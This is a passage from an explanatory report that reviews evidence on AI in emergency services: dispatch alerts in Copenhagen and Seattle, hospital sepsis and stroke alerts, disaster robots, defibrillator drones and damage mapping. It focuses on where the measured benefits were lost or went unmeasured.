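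Some of the benefit was lost because the servers were too small and the software processed only 75% of incoming calls. It recognised 85% of the cardiac arrests in those calls, so it could have flagged about 64% of all arrests, fewer than the 77.5% that dispatchers recognised by themselves. Laboratory studies of human-machine teams rarely include a machine that is unavailable for a quarter of the work.

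The trial measured what dispatchers did and was not designed to measure survival. Blomberg and colleagues report that 31.8% of patients regained a pulse with the alert shown and 28.9% with it hidden, a difference that could easily be chance.

### Prompts on Seattle's emergency line

Michael Sayre, a co-author of the trial, is also the medical director of the Seattle Fire Department, which has worked with the Danish company Corti since before the pandemic. The department first used Corti's software to check recordings of completed calls for whether dispatchers had asked the right questions. It began using the software on live medical calls in December 2023, according to *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026) in The Seattle Times.

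Unlike Copenhagen's, the live prompts flag calls that seem minor and advise the dispatcher to transfer the caller to a nurse line in Texas, where nurses can suggest a clinic or an online appointment. The city's ambulance contractor runs the nurse line, and the usual limits on ambulance response times don't apply to calls sent there. Dispatchers make the final decision, and the department says it doesn't penalise those who ignore a prompt.

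A false alarm in Copenhagen sends an ambulance to someone who doesn't need it, while a mistaken prompt in Seattle can delay an ambulance for someone who does, if the dispatcher follows it. In 2022 a retired woman, Pamela Hogan, waited more than ten hours for an ambulance after a transfer to the nurse line, never received care, and was later found dead at home. The live prompts did not exist then, so her death isn't evidence against them, but it shows what a wrong transfer can lead to. The rules on waiting times that applied then are still in force.

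Seattle's dispatchers seem to have responded to the software. The department says that transfers to the nurse line rose by 32% (Corti's news release had put it at 50%). The prompts were also supposed to make dispatchers more consistent, since some transferred callers much more often than others, but Sayre said in 2025 that this had not happened. Dispatchers who already liked the nurse line may have followed the prompts while sceptics ignored them, which would raise the average but leave the differences. Or rising call volumes may have led everyone to transfer more people, with or without prompts. The city had no comparison group, so it can't tell which explanation is right.

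More transfers could be good or bad. Suppose the nurse line used to take 1,000 calls and now takes 1,320 in the same amount of time. If all 320 additional callers had minor problems, the city has kept ambulances free for 320 other emergencies. If 2% of the additional callers needed an ambulance quickly, about six people were put at risk. Researchers would have to follow the transferred callers to see which is closer to the truth, recording how long they waited, how many ended up in hospital and how many died.

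The Seattle Fire Department told Beekman that it had no figures on whether the software improved results for callers. Fire Chief Harold Scoggins acknowledged in September 2026 that the department does not track calls after transfer, according to KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026). Scoggins defended the software as a way to cope with more calls and too few crews. FireRescue1's *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* (2026) reports that city officials were then considering whether to track ambulance waits.

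A dispatcher was in the loop from the start in Seattle, though the public argument there has mostly been about whether a human stays in the loop. A dispatcher who never learns what happened to transferred callers can't find out which prompts were wrong, and so can't judge how far to trust the software. When a complaint sounds mild and the prompt is consistent with it, the dispatcher also has much less to check the prompt against than the intensive-care doctors who rejected extreme doses, because those doctors knew the normal range.

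### A warning from 2019

In November 2026 it emerged that a technology officer in Seattle's government had warned in a 2019 memo, before any of this began, that the software could introduce bias based on accent, disability and race (EMS1, *Tech officer*, 2026). The officer recommended ways to reduce the risk, including a plan to share details with the public, but little seems to have come of them (The Daily Chronicle, *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls*, 2026). Experts have since called on the department to suspend the prompts until it completes a public evaluation.

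The concern about accents is plausible because software of the kind used in Copenhagen first turns speech into text and then classifies the text. If it mishears a caller with a strong accent or slurred speech, words such as "tight chest" may be missing from the text it classifies. In Copenhagen this would mean a missed alert, but the dispatcher would still be listening. In Seattle it could make a serious call look minor and produce a prompt to transfer it. The error is especially dangerous when speech is slurred, because that can be a symptom of a stroke. Nobody has published evidence that this happens in Seattle. The city could check by having people transcribe a sample of calls and comparing the software's errors across groups of callers.

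The department is handling its next project with Corti more openly. In August 2026 it began a pilot, planned to last at least six months, in which software transcribes what paramedics and patients say to each other. Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) sets out the steps. The paramedic tells the patient about the software and leaves it off if the patient refuses. Afterwards the paramedic corrects the transcript, a language model picks out the medically relevant facts, and the paramedic checks them before pasting them into the medical record. If the software's output differs from the paramedic's own notes, the notes take precedence.

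This is a tool in Shneiderman's sense, because it does a narrow task and a person checks each result. The department hopes it will save time and record the timing of blood pressure readings more exactly. But the paramedic now has to read a transcript and a summary as well as take notes, so the pilot will save time only if reading and correcting take less time than typing did. When asked on the form for its metrics, the department answered that it would analyse the data together with Corti. An evaluation involving the seller is better than none, but a timed comparison with crews who don't have the software would be more convincing.

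### How many services use such systems

Like Seattle, the neighbouring counties of Snohomish and Kitsap have begun using AI agents to answer their non-emergency lines. Snohomish also has an AI assistant for emergency calls. Some short-staffed call centres elsewhere are also using AI agents for non-emergency calls, according to Iowa Public Radio's *How AI is lifting the burden on emergency call centers* (2026).

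The broadest figure, from Carey (2026) in *Survey*, published in December, is that 42% of US emergency call centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI. This figure would count a centre where software monitors every call the same as one where a manager has only watched a demonstration. It is based on answers from 740 people who work in emergency communications, who may not represent all centres. They thought AI should start with routine work such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls, and broadly agreed that it would never replace human staff.

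Ambulance crews have had less contact with AI so far. In *From 911 to Hospital*, Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 emergency medical clinicians across the United States. The clinicians saw possible benefits in triage, coordination and training. They worried that AI would be unreliable, miss the context of a scene, slow their work, weaken their professional autonomy and create legal trouble. They also feared it would disturb the shared awareness that lets a crew work together without explaining everything.

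These are clinicians' expectations, mostly about systems they had not used, but one simulation that Hou and colleagues discuss suggests where help might be useful. Paramedics treating a cardiac patient under high stress still carried out well-rehearsed checklist steps, but their communication and later memory of the case got worse. A machine that records what happened and passes it to the hospital would therefore help with tasks that stress impairs, while one that reminds crews of the checklist would help with the part of the job that stress affects least. This is a point in favour of Seattle's transcription pilot.

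### Alerts on hospital wards

Hospitals have more evidence than dispatch centres that alerts can help patients, particularly for sepsis, where a delay in giving antibiotics can be fatal. In 2022 Roy Adams and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University reported on software that monitored patients' records at five hospitals and alerted staff to possible sepsis. The software flagged 6,877 patients with sepsis before they had received antibiotics, and a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours for 4,220 (61%) of them. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, the death rate in hospital was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose alerts were confirmed within three hours than among the rest.

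This is a large difference, but the software may not have caused all of it. How quickly an alert was answered depended on the staff, not on random assignment. A nurse on a well-staffed ward has more time both to answer an alert and to look after the patient, and the adjustment can't fully account for that. The analysis also compared quick responses with slow ones, so it does not show how patients would have fared without the software.

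A randomised trial that Yaseen Arabi and colleagues published in 2025 avoids both problems. It covered about 60,000 patients on 45 wards in five Saudi Arabian hospitals. Every ward eventually received sepsis alerts, but the researchers switched them on in random order, so they could compare wards with and without alerts over the same months. After adjustment, patients on wards with alerts were 15% less likely to die in hospital within 90 days (plausible range 7% to 23%). Staff on those wards also tested more patients' blood for lactate, a sign of poor circulation, and ordered fluids for more patients.

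The Saudi alert used no machine learning, only a fixed rule based on breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state that a nurse could apply by hand. Its success suggests that a more accurate model may not be what hospitals most need. A ward nurse may see a patient only every few hours between other duties, so a simple rule applied without fail can catch a decline that nobody was looking for. A Copenhagen dispatcher, by contrast, was already giving the caller full attention.

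Stroke patients were treated sooner because teams coordinated faster. Juan Carlos Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues reported in 2023 on software that checks brain scans for a blocked major artery and sends an alert to the whole stroke team's phones. Four Houston-area hospitals adopted it in random order. Among the 243 patients who had a clot removed, the time from arrival to the start of the procedure fell by about 11 minutes. The study was too small to show whether more patients recovered their independence.

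Before the software, the patient waited while a radiologist read the scan and several people phoned each other. The alert let them start at the same time. This is what supporters of the teammate view mean by pushing information, and the minutes it saved here were measured. The specialists still looked at the scan themselves before operating, so a false alert would only have made them glance at a phone.

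### Robots in rubble and reactors

Disaster robots have been in use longer than AI in dispatch, but with fewer documented results. Rescuers first used them on a large scale at the World Trade Center in 2001, where small tracked robots went into gaps too narrow or too hot for people and dogs. They helped find human remains but no survivors. Jennifer Casper and Robin Murphy, who studied the deployment, reported that each robot needed two people, one to drive and one to handle the tether and help interpret the pictures. Both were often short of sleep.

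Murphy and Jennifer Burke later proposed a rule that staffing such teams safely takes one person for each vehicle, one for each payload, such as a camera, and one more to watch over everyone's safety. A single drone with a camera therefore needs three people, and two such drones need five. More autonomy could reduce the number of drivers, but someone still has to understand the images. The drone pilots in the NASA simulation each supervised four aircraft, in conditions that rescue teams have seldom had.

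At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, robots measured radiation and took pictures in places where workers could not safely stay. One of them, a Japanese tracked robot called Quince, used a communication cable because thick concrete walls block radio. The cable failed that October while Quince was inside the second reactor building. The robot could still move, but its operators could no longer direct it and had to abandon it there. Supporters of delegation would prepare for such a loss of contact with rules set in advance.

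Even so, every reading the robots took at Fukushima spared a worker some radiation, a benefit that does not depend on finding anyone. In a collapsed building, the equivalent would be the hours that rescuers did not have to spend under an unstable slab. Emergency services could easily record those hours, which might be a fairer measure of a robot's value than the number of survivors found, because even successful searches find few.

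### Drones that arrive before anyone is ready

The most complete record of how drones affect patients comes from western Sweden, where drones carry defibrillators to people in suspected cardiac arrest. In 2023, Sofia Schierbeck and colleagues published the results of about a year of flights.

| Stage | Cases |
|---|---|
| Drone took off | 72 |
| It delivered the defibrillator | 58 |
| It arrived before the ambulance | 37 |
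| The patient really was in cardiac arrest | 18 |
| Someone attached the defibrillator | 6 |
| The defibrillator gave a shock | 2 |
| The patient was alive after 30 days | 1 |

When the drone arrived before the ambulance, it was typically about three minutes ahead, which matters a great deal in a cardiac arrest. But in 12 of the 18 cases where this could have helped, nobody attached the defibrillator before the ambulance came. A caller who is alone has to stop compressions to go outside and fetch it. Most patients in cardiac arrest also have a heart rhythm that a shock can't correct, so even perfect use would have helped only some of them.

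The one patient's survival matters, but without a comparison group nobody can say whether it was due to the drone. Getting a second person to the scene would help the other patients more than a faster drone would. The dispatcher could, for instance, send a neighbour to collect the defibrillator.

### Damage maps and messages

After earthquakes and storms, people have mostly used AI to process images and text, away from the disaster site. Domfeh and Dancy (2025), in *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios*, review 51 studies of people and AI in disasters. One of the few systems they describe in use during a real emergency is AIDR, which sorted Twitter messages after an earthquake in Pakistan. Volunteers labelled a small number of messages, the software learned from these labels and sorted the rest, and the volunteers labelled more to improve it.

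AIDR scored an AUC of 80%, which means it would rank a randomly chosen relevant message above a randomly chosen irrelevant one four times out of five. This can help people decide what to read first, but the score does not measure whether anyone received help sooner. The method also depends on volunteers to keep labelling messages, and Domfeh and Dancy note that they get tired.

Many other results in the review have the same limitation. One system classified disaster videos from YouTube with up to 73% accuracy, and another study reports 99% for detecting wildfires. The language model DisasterResponseGPT can draft a response plan in seconds for people to check. These figures describe only the software's accuracy or speed on test material. An emergency manager would also want to know how long the checking takes and whether the plan still works when roads are blocked.

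Automated damage assessment has progressed further into practical use. During the response to Hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024, Thomas Manzini and colleagues at Texas A&M University used a model to assess building damage from drone images. It assessed 415 buildings in about 18 minutes. The team had trained 91 disaster workers to use such results. After the Myanmar earthquake in March 2025, Microsoft used satellite images of Mandalay to identify 515 buildings as at least 80% damaged and another 1,524 as partly damaged. The company advised aid groups to verify the results on the ground.

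In Mandalay, the slow step was getting a satellite image. Clouds covered the city at first, so the analysts had to wait for another satellite to pass, and the software's speed could not make up for the hours lost. Images from above also miss buildings whose ground floor has collapsed under an intact roof, where rescuers would expect to find people trapped. A crew that used a map made from these images to choose where to search might pass by those buildings, and nothing on the map would show the mistake.

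Neither deployment showed how much sooner rescuers reached anyone. Working that out would require a record of when each team received the map, which building it then chose and where it would otherwise have gone. Few teams will write that down during a disaster, but a coordinator could ask each crew for its planned route just before releasing the map and log any change. The changes would measure reliance on the map, much as weight of advice does.

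### Where accuracy was lost

In each of these five cases, the machine's benefit was lost or went unmeasured at a different point.

| Setting | What the machine did well | Where the benefit was lost or went unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen dispatch | Recognised more arrests than dispatchers | Server failures, false alarms, and recognised arrests without compression instructions |
| Seattle dispatch | Prompted more transfers | Nobody followed the callers |
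| Hospital sepsis alerts | Drew attention to patients who were getting worse | Staff confirmed 61% of useful alerts within three hours at Johns Hopkins |
| Swedish drones | Often beat the ambulance | Bystanders attached 6 of 18 defibrillators |
| Damage maps | Assessed hundreds of buildings in minutes | Cloud, hidden damage, and no record of what crews did next |

The alerts that helped gave people information they lacked and could act on at once. The Houston team learned of a blocked artery without waiting for a phone call, and the Saudi nurses learned that a patient they weren't watching had got worse. The Copenhagen dispatchers, by contrast, got alerts about something most of them were about to find out anyway. This agrees with the simulations in which messages helped weak teams more than strong ones. For a service deciding where to try AI, whether staff would get new information they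 can act on at once is a better guide than the model's accuracy.

There is little evidence from real services that hurried professionals follow a machine blindly. Dispatchers in Copenhagen overlooked correct alerts, and the trauma clinicians similarly overlooked correct recommendations. But unlike the simulations, none of these trials deliberately gave staff wrong advice, and some of Seattle's rise in transfers could be due to overreliance, which nobody has looked for.

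Much of what the simulations suggest has not been tested in real settings. These studies did not vary whether staff saw advice before or after forming their own view, examine whether sensors can detect when a nurse is overloaded, or test a robot that begins with a remembered routine. The longest lasted months or a few years, and none measured whether staff became worse at the work when the machine was switched off.

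Copenhagen's method could answer some of these questions cheaply. A dispatch centre that already runs such software could hide a random share of its prompts and follow what happens to the callers. Since the centre knows how many calls were waiting, it could also compare the effect of prompts in quiet and busy hours. Dispatchers might follow wrong prompts more often when the queue was long but, with prompts hidden, make the same mistakes no more often in busy hours than in quiet ones. That result would be the first good evidence from real emergencies that time pressure makes professionals rely too much on a machine.
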